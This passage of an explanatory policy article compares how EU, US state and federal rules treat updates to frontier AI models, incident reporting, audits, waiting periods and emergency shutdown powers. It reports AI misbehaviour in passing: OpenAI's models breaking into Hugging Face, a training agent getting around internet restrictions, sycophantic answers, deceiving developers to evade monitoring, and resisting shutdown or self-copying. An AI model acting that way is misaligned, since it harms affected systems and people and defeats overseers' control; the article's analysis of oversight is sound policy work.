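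The product's name therefore doesn't determine whether a model counts as new. DeepSeek made V3.2 by converting an existing model, so V3.2 and V3 probably count as one model despite their different attention mechanisms. V4 is a new model because DeepSeek pretrained it from scratch. If GPT-6.2 Astra came from the same base model as the shelved GPT-6.1, the EU would treat them as versions of one model.

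Under a different rule, another company that modifies the model becomes the provider of a new model if it uses more than a third of the computing that went into training the original. DeepSeek's conversion used about 6% as many tokens as V3's pretraining, so an outsider doing the same to someone else's model would probably fall far short of a third. An outsider can also remove a model's refusals with much less training than that. The threshold is easy to check, but it is a poor measure of how much more dangerous a modification makes a model.

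Providers still have to reassess their own models after important updates. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), drafted by independent experts, sets out the procedure. Signing is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign has to show in another way that it complies with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole Code, xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

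Companies that sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI must give the EU's AI Office a "Model Report" on a model's risks and safeguards before putting it on the market, the law firm BCLP explains in *The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. They must also repeat the full risk management process before a significant update, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University.

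Whether an update is significant depends on the company's earlier reasons for considering the risks acceptable. If it has grounds to believe that something has materially undermined those reasons, it must update the report. The Code gives several examples:

- Further post-training, new tools or more computing per answer have materially changed what the model can do or tends to do.
- People use the model in materially different ways.
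- A serious incident or a near miss has occurred, involving this model or a similar one.
- New evidence suggests that the earlier risk assessment was wrong.

If the company makes such a change on purpose, it must finish the new assessment and the updated report before users get the new version. Otherwise, it has a "reasonable" time to finish them. It then has five business days to give the AI Office the updated report. The Office may accept an interim version first and wait up to 15 business days for the full one, so a model can be on sale for three weeks before officials receive the full report.

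The Code also requires each company to provide an update on its most capable models at least every six months. A company can skip it if the model hasn't changed, if a more capable one will replace it within a month, or if it is about as safe as a model that has already been through the process.

### What counts as a modified model in the three states

California's SB 53 has applied since 1 January 2026, according to the law firm ZwillGen. *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the full text of the law in the AGORA database, requires a developer to publish a "transparency report" when it deploys "a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing frontier model". The developer may publish the report on launch day, and no official has to approve it.

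The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) have the same trigger. None of the three laws defines "substantially modified". Large developers must publish a safety framework that explains how they decide whether a modification is substantial. Each developer therefore writes the test and applies it to its own models, but it can be fined for breaking its framework.

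A large developer can change the definition in its framework, though. If the change is material, it has 30 days to publish the new framework and its reasons. In 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-5.1 with GPT-5.2 after 29 days, so a company could narrow its definition, release an update without a report and replace that update before it has to explain the change.

Another California law defines substantial modification more precisely. It requires developers to document their training data each time they offer Californians a substantially modified generative AI system, according to CalMatters' page on SB 53. The law counts any update that materially changes how the system works or performs, including retraining. Most post-trained versions would meet this test, and a prompt that changed the answers enough might too. But the documentation covers only the data, so it is little help in judging whether the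 update is safe.

The basic transparency report gives the release date, the model's supported languages, its intended uses and any restrictions on them, and a way to contact the company. Large developers also summarise their assessments of "catastrophic risk" and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. A catastrophic risk is one that could contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage, through a weapon, an autonomous crime or a loss of control. A system card that contains all this meets the requirement, so companies that already publish one for every named release have little extra work.

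An update that makes a model more sycophantic would be hard to catch under these rules. OpenAI expected its April 2025 update to GPT-4o to have only a small effect, so if SB 53 had been in force, the company could have decided that the modification wasn't substantial. Even a full report would have dealt with catastrophic risks, which don't obviously include sycophancy.

The three states' laws also require the report at launch, but they don't require the developer to revise it if someone later discovers that a risk is higher than the developer thought. For example, 25 days after GPT-6 Astra launched, the UK AI Security Institute published its higher rate of simulated attacks by the model. Such a finding could be grounds for an update under the Code of Practice. SB 53 forbids materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but not statements that were reasonable when the company made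 them in good faith.

New York could close this gap. The governor first signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and negotiated amendments with the legislature, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The amended act creates an office in the Department of Financial Services that may require further information from developers, including after an incident.

Illinois' law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but large developers don't need a published safety framework until 1 January 2028. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* (2026), written before the governor signed the bill, gives 2028 as the start date for transparency reports too, but the enacted text sets no separate date for them. Developers might therefore have to publish the basic report from 2027, even though the risk summaries depend on a framework they don't need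 until 2028.

### Models that companies use only internally

Under the state laws, a developer "deploys" a model when it makes the model available to a third party for use. Giving the model to an outside tester or using it inside the company doesn't count. Anthropic therefore needed no transparency report while only its own staff used Mythos in early 2026. Supplying Mythos to selected partners in April probably was a deployment, and the model's system card is dated that month.

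Every three months, large developers send the state a confidential summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. In California, a company may choose another reasonable schedule and inform the state, while in New York the state's office has to agree to the schedule. Three months is slightly longer than the average gap of 11 weeks between leading public models from OpenAI or Anthropic. A company could start using a model internally just after sending one summary and release it before the next is due.

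### How soon companies have to report incidents

| Rules | In force | Usual deadline | Shorter deadline | Outside checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Duties since August 2025, enforcement since 2 August 2026 | 10 days for a death, 15 days for serious harm to health, property, the environment or fundamental rights | 2 days for disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach | Independent evaluation of new models, with exceptions |
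| California SB 53 | 1 January 2026 | 15 days | 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | No compulsory audit |
| New York RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | 72 hours | The same as in California | No compulsory audit |
| Illinois SB 315 | 1 January 2027 | 72 hours | The same as in California | Yearly audit from 2028 |

The deadlines start at different moments. California's 15 days begin when the developer discovers the incident. In New York and Illinois, the 72 hours begin once the developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred, so it can't wait until it has finished investigating. Under the EU's Code, the deadline starts only once the developer knows that its model was involved.

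The Act only requires providers of the riskiest models to report serious incidents "without undue delay". The Code sets deadlines in days, and also requires a progress report every four weeks until the problem is resolved and a final report within 60 days after that. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* notes that these duties apply throughout a model's life, including before launch. The law firm Latham & Watkins criticises the Code for leaving open the criteria for reporting an incident, which gives companies some leeway.

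The state laws list four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- Someone gains access to a model's weights, steals them or alters them, and this leads to death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk actually causes harm.
- A developer loses control of a model, which causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, and this shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Tests designed to provoke this behaviour don't count.

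Few of the failures that prompted companies to change their models in 2025 and 2026 would qualify. Grok's praise of Hitler, Anthropic's serving faults and the bypass of Fable 5's safeguards caused no known harm of this kind. The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's models could probably qualify only under the fourth heading, since nobody reported deaths, injuries or a billion dollars in damage.

The public learns about these incidents much later, because the original reports are confidential. California will publish annual anonymous summaries from 1 January 2027 and New York from 1 January 2028. Illinois will start publishing its own annual summaries by the beginning of 2029.

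### Audits and enforcement

Of the three states, only Illinois requires independent audits, as Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) notes. From 2028, a large developer has to hire an auditor every year. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The auditor sees unredacted documents, though the developer may require that they be viewed on its premises and may restrict note-taking. The developer has to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it.

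At 11 weeks per release, a yearly audit would cover nearly five leading models. Auditors can check whether the company followed its procedures, including its test for a substantial modification, but they might report a skipped assessment long after the model has gone out of use. At the federal level, the White House Super Intelligence Force has a much earlier deadline, 31 December 2026, for hiring external auditors.

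The maximum fine in California is $1 million per violation. In New York and Illinois, it is $1 million for the first violation and $3 million for each later one. The European Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of $20 billion, 3% is $600 million, which is 200 times New York's highest fine for one violation.

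Enforcement takes time even after the duties apply. In February 2026 a watchdog group accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI disagreed and said the wording of its safety framework had been ambiguous. The attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. The dispute shows that when companies write their own rules, vague wording makes violations harder to prove.

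### What the US federal government can require

An executive order, such as the one of 2 June 2026, instructs federal agencies. It can bind private companies only if a statute or the Constitution authorizes it to. In the government's view, export-control law authorized the order that led Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 ten days later.

Early government testing of Anthropic's models depends on a promise the company made when Fable 5 returned. The promise covers only material advances relevant to national security, not every revised version. No law requires Anthropic to submit a model for approval, but the threat of a new licence requirement gives it a strong reason to cooperate.

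State and federal rules may eventually overlap less. All three states let developers meet their incident-reporting rules by following equivalent federal ones, if the state has formally recognised them. Illinois also requires the federal rules to include comparable outside audits. For now, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* describes New York's separate standard as in tension with the Trump administration's push for a single national law.

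### Three changes under each set of rules

Suppose a large developer sells a frontier model in Europe and the United States. It edits the system prompt, retrains a safety classifier and then releases a newly post-trained version. The table shows the likely legal consequences, including those in New York and Illinois once their rules apply.

| Change | Time to prepare it | EU | The three states | US federal government |
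|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edited system prompt | Hours to days, or weeks with long testing | Usually no new report, unless the edit materially increases the risk | A report only if the company considers the modification substantial | No routine duty |
| Retrained classifier | Weeks | A new assessment if weaker protection undermines the earlier case for safety | Probably no report, because the model itself hasn't changed | Anthropic has promised to share safeguards it builds in response to significant bypasses |
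| Newly post-trained version | Weeks, or at least 38 days in OpenAI's update for users in distress | The same model, but a new assessment and report before release if the risk has materially changed | A report by launch day if the modification is substantial | Anthropic has promised early access if the model is a material advance relevant to national security |

Classifier changes are the hardest case because the states require a report for a modified *model*, and a classifier is usually a separate program. A company could publish a careful assessment of a model whose classifier has a wide safety margin, then narrow the margin a week later, letting through more harmful requests. This might count as a substantial modification under the company's framework, but the state laws don't clearly require that.

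The EU's rules better fit a change like Anthropic's revision of Fable 5's biology classifier, because they require the company to consider whether its whole safety argument still holds. It would hold if the revised classifier missed no more dangerous requests than the old one, but if it missed many more, Anthropic would have to reassess the model before releasing the change. Anthropic has not published the figures outsiders would need to tell which is the case.

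Urgent repairs face fewer legal obstacles. Adding a stricter filter normally strengthens the case that a model is safe, so it doesn't trigger a new assessment under the Code. Rolling back restores a version the company has already assessed. Neither EU nor state rules would normally force a developer to leave a dangerous version running while it completes the paperwork.

### When the duty arrives after the change has gone

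OpenAI decided on 27 April 2025 that its sycophantic GPT-4o update fell short, and finished rolling it back about two days later. If the update had counted as a reportable incident and the reporting deadlines had run from 27 April, New York's 72-hour deadline would have fallen on 30 April, about a day after the rollback, and California's 15-day deadline on 12 May.

Even a 24-hour reporting deadline can be too long for a prompt change. xAI switched off Grok's reply bot on the same day that staff noticed its hateful answers, so a report sent the next morning would have described a prompt no longer in use. That report could still have helped officials find out why xAI's reforms had failed and whether the company was likely to repeat the mistake. But a late report is much less useful to someone deciding whether to keep using the product.

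The deadlines do not shorten the search for a fault. In 2025 Anthropic misdirected some requests for a month before it began to deploy a fix. A legal deadline of one day or 15 days from discovery would not have helped during most of that month.

Regular updates have a similar problem. Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, so a six-monthly update under the EU's Code would be due around 9 December. By then the company had released Fable 5.1 and 5.2 and retrained the original model's classifiers at least twice. If Fable 5 is no longer among its most capable models, Anthropic doesn't have to provide the update. Any useful information has to come from the reports on the newer versions, or from updates that the individual changes triggered.

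### Where the law can act within a day

The fastest action on record came on 12 June, when Commerce ordered Anthropic to restrict Fable 5 and the company had roughly 90 minutes to comply. The order used neither the state laws nor the EU's.

The states' 24-hour rule, by contrast, gives the authorities information but no new power to stop the model. Police or public safety agencies may be able to act under other laws, such as those on cybercrime. SB 53 provides for penalties but, as ZwillGen notes, leaves out several requirements of an earlier California bill, SB 1047, including one that developers be able to shut a model down completely. New York and Illinois have adopted shorter reporting deadlines than California, and Illinois has added audits, but neither has included the shutdown requirement.

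Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can demand documents, examine a model through its API or source code, and require a provider to reduce a serious risk. It can also restrict a model's sale in the EU or have the model withdrawn or recalled. Before taking such a measure, it normally has to give the provider at least ten working days to respond. Apart from Anthropic's biggest routing and compiler faults, most of the failures described above ended sooner than that.

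The Commission can skip the hearing if the matter is too urgent to wait, such as a danger to health or safety. In principle, it could then act on the day it learns of a problem. But it would first need evidence of the danger, and the company has at least two days to report even an attack on critical infrastructure. A recall would also do little about an open-weight model.

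## Should the cycle of release and revision be slowed?

There is a good case for slowing the steps that make models more capable, but a much weaker one for slowing repairs. A rule that delayed both equally would make users wait longer for fixes to known faults. Most current proposals therefore target new frontier models or emergencies, but a single update often both repairs a model and makes it more capable.

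In September 2026, two months after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, Anthropic's chief executive called for a slower pace in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). Amodei wants companies to take enough time to make each model safe, and outside evaluators to confirm that they have, but he doesn't want to halt training. He thinks a pause in 2023 would have achieved little, because the models were then too weak to reveal much about the dangers of stronger ones. Today's models can deceive people and carry out cyberattacks, so researchers can study these problems directly. He believes one or two extra years of such work could greatly reduce the risk.

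Delay can also do harm by postponing medical cures. Amodei, who expects AI to speed up such cures, lost his father to a disease that became curable a few years later. Others reject the premise that AI is dangerous enough to justify delay. President Trump called the claim that AI will destroy the world a "hoax", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026).

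### Waiting periods

Amodei's main worry is recursive self-improvement, in which AI models help build better AI models. In November he proposed a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, during which a company could not use a significantly more capable model to improve future ones. A government agency could extend the period. As a first step, Anthropic promised to wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) quotes both the proposal and the promise.

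A waiting period can limit how a lab uses a model internally before release, which release rules don't cover. Anthropic had Mythos for at least 101 days before the public got Fable 5. A 90-day wait would have kept Mythos out of capability research for most of that time, and testers could have examined it before it influenced its successor.

Häggström, who wants companies to stop altogether, finds 14 days absurdly short. If six more generations of Claude lead to a model that nobody can control, he calculates, the rule buys humanity 6 × 14 = 84 days. He assumes for the sake of argument that no progress happens during the wait. In practice the company can carry on with its previous model, so the delay is shorter. If the new model would make research *s* times as fast as the old one, then:

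**delay per generation = waiting period × (1 − 1/s)**

For example, the old model takes 60 days to do the work that a model twice as useful would do in 30, so the company loses 30 days.

| Speed of research with the new model | Delay from a 14-day wait | Delay from a 60-day wait | Delay from a 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 times as fast | about 2 days | 10 days | 15 days |
| Twice as fast | 7 days | 30 days | 45 days |
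| No research possible without it | 14 days | 60 days | 90 days |

A waiting period therefore slows research only a little while AI contributes little to it, and slows it more as the danger of self-improvement grows. But if a new model doubles the speed of research, Anthropic's trial would add only 42 days over Häggström's six generations, half the number of days he allowed.

The wait may be more useful for finding problems than for gaining time. Two weeks is over four times as long as Apollo Research had with GPT-6 Astra, but the UK AI Security Institute published its higher rate of simulated attacks 25 days after that model's launch. If testers need that long, a 14-day wait is too short and a 60-day wait is probably enough.

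The rule also has two gaps. Anthropic exempts work on alignment, security and safety, and Tech Trenches points out that the company itself decides what belongs in those categories. A better method for teaching a model to follow instructions, for example, makes it both safer and more useful. Closing this gap requires someone who can see which jobs the new model is running. A developer could also advance in several steps, each too small to count as significant. Regulators could prevent this by measuring the total gain since the last wait.

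### Evaluators inside the companies

Amodei therefore calls embedded evaluators the key to verifying any promise about pace. These are outside experts with lasting, employee-like access to a company's systems and staff. He compares them to the supervisors regulators sometimes place inside banks. The evaluators would check training processes as well as finished models, and report incidents. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he says they can check "at the level of nuts and bolts" whether a company follows its own rules.

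METR's review of Anthropic gives some idea of what such access can produce. METR's researchers worked there from 12 August to 29 October, about as long as the average gap between Anthropic's leading models. They examined internal data, interviewed staff, and estimated that capability on well-specified tasks was improving 1.3 to 3 times as fast as before. They attributed about 80% of the speed-up to Anthropic's own use of AI. Tests of public models could not have shown this. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, according to Tech Trenches.

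Zvi praises Anthropic and OpenAI for letting evaluators in but says neither has delivered the full access it promised, partly because the companies want to protect their intellectual property. Like other outside testers, embedded evaluators depend on the companies' goodwill. According to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026), Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors feel "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the laboratories.

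California's expert panel has suggested that the state license auditors, revoke the licences of those who lose their independence, and possibly decide which auditor evaluates which company. An auditor who criticised one laboratory would then have less reason to fear losing work. Embedded evaluators would add little delay, since they can work while development continues, but they can't stop a release unless a law or contract gives them that power.

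### Approval before release

Government approval would give an outsider that power. In June 2026 Amodei proposed an agency that could block or withdraw models that pose unacceptable risks, and compared it to the Federal Aviation Administration, which inspects aircraft designs before they enter service. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* lists four areas where he wanted compulsory outside tests: cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research.

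Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal had already introduced a bill that goes further than most later ones. Companies would have to submit any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations to the Department of Energy for testing before they could sell it. According to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, the department could demand the model's code, training data and weights, and companies that broke the rules would pay daily fines.

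The best argument for approval is that some harms, such as the release of dangerous open weights, can't be undone. Approval also removes some of the commercial pressure to cut testing short, since a competitor can't gain a few weeks by skipping it.

The main objection is the delay. In June, Trump signed an executive order that asks companies to voluntarily submit models to the government up to 30 days before giving them to trusted partners (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026, *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). A new leading model appears every 11 weeks, so 30 days is about 39% of the cycle. The government can reduce the delay by testing while the company runs its own checks, as long as someone repeats the important tests on the final version.

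An approval system also needs a rule for updates. Officials can use a limit based on computing power to decide which models to test, but not which revisions to test again. If GPT-4o had needed approval only once, its five later updates would not have needed any.

### Safety cases before training

Approval before release comes too late to prevent harms that happen inside the company, such as the theft of weights or an attack by a model during tests. Some proposals therefore call for a safety case before training begins. A safety case is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The nuclear industry has long relied on them. The developer might have to show that thieves could not easily take the weights, that its safeguards could contain the abilities it expects the model to have, and that it would stop training if the model exceeded those abilities.

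Amodei's fifth principle for legislation could slow the cycle of release and revision. It would block the training or deployment of models that reach certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security, according to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press report published by WPXI.

Developers can't reliably predict what a model will be able to do, so a safety case written before training rests partly on guesses. They could instead make the case for one part of the run at a time, training to an agreed checkpoint, then testing the model and updating the case before continuing. If a 54-day run like DeepSeek-V3's stopped three times for five days of tests each, it would take 28% longer. The developer could avoid most of that delay by testing each checkpoint while training continued, but it would have to accept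 a few days of training beyond the tested point.

The choice of who judges the argument matters as much as its content. Zvi worries that companies could game compulsory risk reports, and notes that Anthropic wrote a framework to comply with SB 53 that is separate from the policy it had already published. A well-written document would be less likely to satisfy an evaluator who knows the company's systems.

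### The power to stop a model in an emergency

Lawmakers have put more effort into emergency powers than into approval for every release. On 19 November, Congresswoman Sara Jacobs's office announced the SAFE AI Act in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). The two Democrats and one Republican behind it want compulsory safety frameworks, incident reports, outside checks and civil penalties. They published an outline and were still asking experts to comment on the bill's wording.

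The FRONTIER Act is further along. Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced it in July. It would create an under secretary of commerce for AI security, who could license independent organisations to assess the companies. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, describes the bill's duties as increasing with a system's capabilities. Companies that only use other firms' models would have the fewest duties.

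Trahan has since reworked the bill, and Obernolte has not signed on to the changes. The new version would add disclosure and audits for recursive self-improvement, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

California's plan grew out of an order Governor Gavin Newsom gave in September. Two years earlier, he had vetoed SB 1047, which contained some of the same measures, as CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) reports. Anthropic showed lawmakers its own draft bill in October. The bill's conditions for stopping a model, which CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* describes, are narrower than those of the other proposals.

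| Proposal | When officials could stop a model | Who would decide | Effect on state laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act (outline) | It poses a serious and immediate danger | The federal government | States could adopt stronger rules |
| FRONTIER Act | A company's actions create an "imminent catastrophic risk" | The Secretary of Commerce | The July version would move the states' frontier safety rules to the federal level; the reworked one would override only weaker state laws |
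| California's plan | It poses an imminent catastrophic threat that the company can't or won't contain | State officials | Would itself become state law |
| Anthropic's draft | It creates a foreseeable, imminent risk of over $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring over 50 people | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request | Would override certain state laws |

The proposals balance speed and fairness differently. Under Anthropic's draft, the government would have to persuade a judge before it could stop a model. Under California's plan, an order would stay in force while the company challenged it in court, according to Al Bayan's *كاليفورنيا تتحرك لانتزاع زر إيقاف الذكاء الاصطناعي من الشركات*. Officials could act within hours, but customers could lose weeks of access because of a mistaken order, as some believe happened with Fable 5. A compromise would let officials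 act at once but make the order expire after a few days unless a judge extended it.

California's panel treats a shutdown as the last resort. Under its plan, companies and their cloud providers would have to prepare for one together, including ways to halt training and disable agents. Independent experts would regularly test whether a model could resist the shutdown or copy itself elsewhere. Companies would have to report serious incidents to the state within 48 hours instead of 15 days, and imminent catastrophic risks within 24 hours. The panel concedes that models already running on independent outside servers are hard to disable.

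None of these emergency powers would slow ordinary releases, because their thresholds are high. Their success depends more on whether someone detects the danger in time. California's other recommendations could affect the pace more. They would let the state limit the use of AI to design AI, and would require companies to disclose how much computing power they use to automate their research.

It is too early to say which of these ideas will become law. California's legislators can introduce bills from 7 December. Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January, but Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) expects divided government to make the scope and timing of any law uncertain.

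### Why approval for every change would backfire

If companies needed approval for every change, users would have to wait for safety fixes too. Anthropic needed at most 18 days to build and test the classifier that let it bring back Fable 5. A 30-day review afterwards would have more than doubled the wait. For a faulty system prompt that takes an hour to correct, almost all of the delay would come from the review.

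Review can still be worthwhile, because some fixes do harm. The choice depends on two quantities:

**harm from waiting = harm per day × days of review**

**harm avoided = chance that the fix is bad × chance that the review notices × harm the bad fix would do**

Suppose a flaw produces ten dangerous answers a day until it is fixed. Suppose also that one fix in 20 has a serious side effect, which would cause 1,000 dangerous answers before anyone noticed, and that a review catches half of these bad fixes. During a 30-day review, the flaw would produce 300 dangerous answers, while the review would prevent 25 on average. A two-day review that caught bad fixes equally well would prevent the same number, while the flaw would produce only 20. These numbers are invented, but they show why a regulator should review urgent repairs within days or after release, if at all.

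Unlike delaying a fix, delaying a new model leaves no known flaw open if the old model works well enough. Customers do lose the new model's benefits while they wait.

### An exemption for stricter safeguards

Changes intended to make a model safer don't always do so, which is a problem with the simple solution of exempting changes that only tighten safeguards from a slowdown. OpenAI's October 2025 update improved answers to people in distress, but the new version gave more false answers to factual questions. A retrained classifier may catch a new attack but miss one it used to catch, and a wider safety margin can stop a security team from using the model to repair its own software.

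The exemption would work better if it depended on the type of change. Some changes can't let through a request that the old system would have blocked:

- **A lower blocking threshold.** The same classifier blocks everything it blocked before, and more.
- **An additional classifier.** The company keeps the old one and blocks a request if either of them objects. This uses more computing and causes more false alarms.
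- **Tighter access.** Fewer customers can use the model, or they can send fewer requests.
- **A rollback.** Users return to a version that has already passed its checks, although the old version may have flaws of its own.

A company could make these changes immediately and notify the regulator afterwards. Post-training would not qualify, because it can change any answer the model gives. Replacing one classifier with another would not qualify either, even if the new one is better on average. False alarms could still build up under the exemption, so it would need a time limit. After perhaps 30 days, the company would have to justify the stricter setting or replace it with something more precise.

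### Change plans agreed in advance

The regulation of medical software offers a model for changes outside the exemption. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) allows the maker of a device that contains AI to submit a "predetermined change control plan" along with the device. The plan describes the changes the company expects to make, how it will build and test them, and their benefits and risks. Once the FDA authorises the plan, the company can make those changes without a new application each time. Any change outside the plan needs a fresh review.

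A plan for Fable 5's biology classifier might let Anthropic retrain it at any time, as long as the new version catches at least as many harmful requests in a secret test set as the old one and stays below a fixed rate of false alarms. An auditor would run the test in a day. Under such a plan, Anthropic could have released the August revision right after the test, and the public would have had some assurance that it missed no more harmful requests than the version it replaced.

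Medical software usually has a narrow task, though, such as finding tumours on scans. Nobody can list everything that a general-purpose model should keep doing correctly. The sycophantic GPT-4o update would probably have passed under a change plan, because OpenAI had no test for sycophancy. Companies might also train towards the agreed tests and neglect everything else. Change plans therefore suit classifiers, routing rules and small post-training updates with well-understood effects. New base models, and updates that make a model much more capable, need a wider investigation.

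### What the voluntary pauses have shown

Companies have already slowed down several times without a law requiring it. OpenAI announced on 18 August 2026 that it had paused some reinforcement learning for two weeks after the attack on Hugging Face. It kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra*. On 20 September, an agent in another training run got around the company's internet restrictions. The Press Trust of India reported that OpenAI then paused all other training, evaluation and tool use with its most capable models. OpenAI set no end date and said it would resume training once it was confident in its additional safeguards.

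The pauses had little visible effect on OpenAI's release schedule. GPT-6 Astra came out six days after the largest run resumed. GPT-6.2 Astra followed 75 days later, slightly sooner than the company's average of 78. OpenAI might have released models even faster without the pauses, and it did shelve GPT-6.1. But a company with several models in development can easily pause for two weeks without much change to its release schedule.

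Anthropic delayed an earlier stage, moving the pretraining of its next model from November to January. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes this as one of the steps the company has taken on its own. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei's explanation that Anthropic had raised the standard of security and alignment it required. Amodei says that no incident prompted the decision. The six-week delay is more than half the usual gap between Anthropic's releases, but customers may not notice it for months because the company can keep improving its existing base models.

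Outsiders can't verify the delay because, as Tech Trenches points out, nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date or will see when training begins. A commenter under StanislavKrym's post asks whether the company had just finished a pretraining run and would have used its chips for post-training anyway. Another commenter replies that an employee would probably expose a fake pause.

Anthropic had already told investors on 26 October that it was delaying a new base model by more than a month. A false statement in a prospectus can have legal consequences, so the company probably did delay the model. This is better evidence than the fear of whistleblowers, but it doesn't show how much progress the company gave up. An embedded evaluator could compare the old schedule with the new one and check what the chips were used for during the delay.

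The company's shares rose 15.9% on the day Amodei announced the delay. An index provider was adding the stock that day, which forced some funds to buy, so the rise is weak evidence of how investors judged the delay's cost.

### The charge of regulatory capture

Some critics think Anthropic wants rules to hold back its competitors. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's lead AI official, accused the company's co-founder Jack Clark of a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, reports the charge but considers Clark and Amodei sincere.

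The timing of some announcements has fed the suspicion. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) notes that Anthropic had reportedly filed confidentially to go public days before it suggested in June 2026 that laboratories slow down or pause. Tech Trenches adds that a newly listed company with $81 billion from its share sale can afford compulsory tests and waiting periods much more easily than a small company trying to catch up.

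Amodei replies that Anthropic has supported regulation even when this drew accusations of hype or regulatory capture. His proposed law would cover only companies at or near the frontier, so most small firms would be exempt. He also wants companies to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness, even if they followed every rule. According to Lotz, Amodei argues that a federal law should leave states free to go further in most areas. Anthropic's October draft would have overridden some state rules, but two days after the press reported on it, one of the company's policy leads said Anthropic would revise that part.

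Sincere people can still propose rules that help their own company, so a rule's effect matters more than its proposer's motive. A waiting period hurts the leading company most, because competitors with less advanced models can keep working without one, while a fixed bill for audits hurts newcomers most. Lawmakers who worry about regulatory capture could therefore keep the waiting period and pay for some of the audits with public money.

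### Foreign competition and open weights

If American companies slow down and Chinese ones do not, the Chinese companies may catch up. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Trump answered calls for a slowdown by saying "whoever wins AI wins". Amodei, who shares part of this concern, considers a full stop "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he believes authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. He estimates that American laboratories are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead.

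How much time a company would lose to a mandatory wait depends on how much each new model speeds up research. Suppose an American company takes 77 days per generation, and the law imposes a wait of 60 to 90 days on each. If the newest model makes research 1.2 times as fast, the company loses about six to nine weeks a year. If it makes research twice as fast, the company loses 15 to 19 weeks. A company could lose most of a six-month lead in less than two years if its Chinese competitors kept their own pace.

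They might not, since they also learn from American models, including through distillation (training a model on the answers of a stronger one). Amodei would protect the lead with tighter chip controls, better security against theft, and measures against unauthorised distillation. China's *Global Times* newspaper rejects the plan as an attempt to preserve American dominance. American policy has been inconsistent. Lau and colleagues report that by May the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 advanced chips for Chinese buyers, although none had shipped.

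A waiting period is even less effective when weights are open, because anyone who downloads a powerful model can use it for AI research the same day, and no agency can check. But open weights are also the strongest reason to delay a release. A company that hosts its own model can correct it within days, so regulators can accept more uncertainty at launch. An open-weight developer can't correct copies that people have already downloaded, and should have to do more testing before release. If only American developers had to do this, however, users could download a Chinese model instead.

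### Slowing down alone or together

Häggström thinks a company that may be about to destroy the world should stop, regardless of what its rivals do. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post uses rough numbers to argue the opposite. If the chance of things going well is 80% when Anthropic builds advanced AI but only 60% when someone else does, the commenter argues, Anthropic makes the world less safe by leaving the race.

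The conclusion can change if rivals might follow. Suppose the chance of a good outcome rises to 95% when everyone stops. If the others follow with probability *r*, stopping first gives a chance of 0.95*r* + 0.6(1 − *r*), which is better than 80% when *r* is above 57%. The required probability is far lower for people who believe the companies are much more dangerous than the commenter assumes.

Companies could avoid this gamble by agreeing to slow down together, but agreements between competitors to hold back products can break antitrust law. Amodei says some forms of coordination would need government support. The United States and China have so far agreed on a channel for reporting incidents, which is much less than a shared limit that either country could verify.

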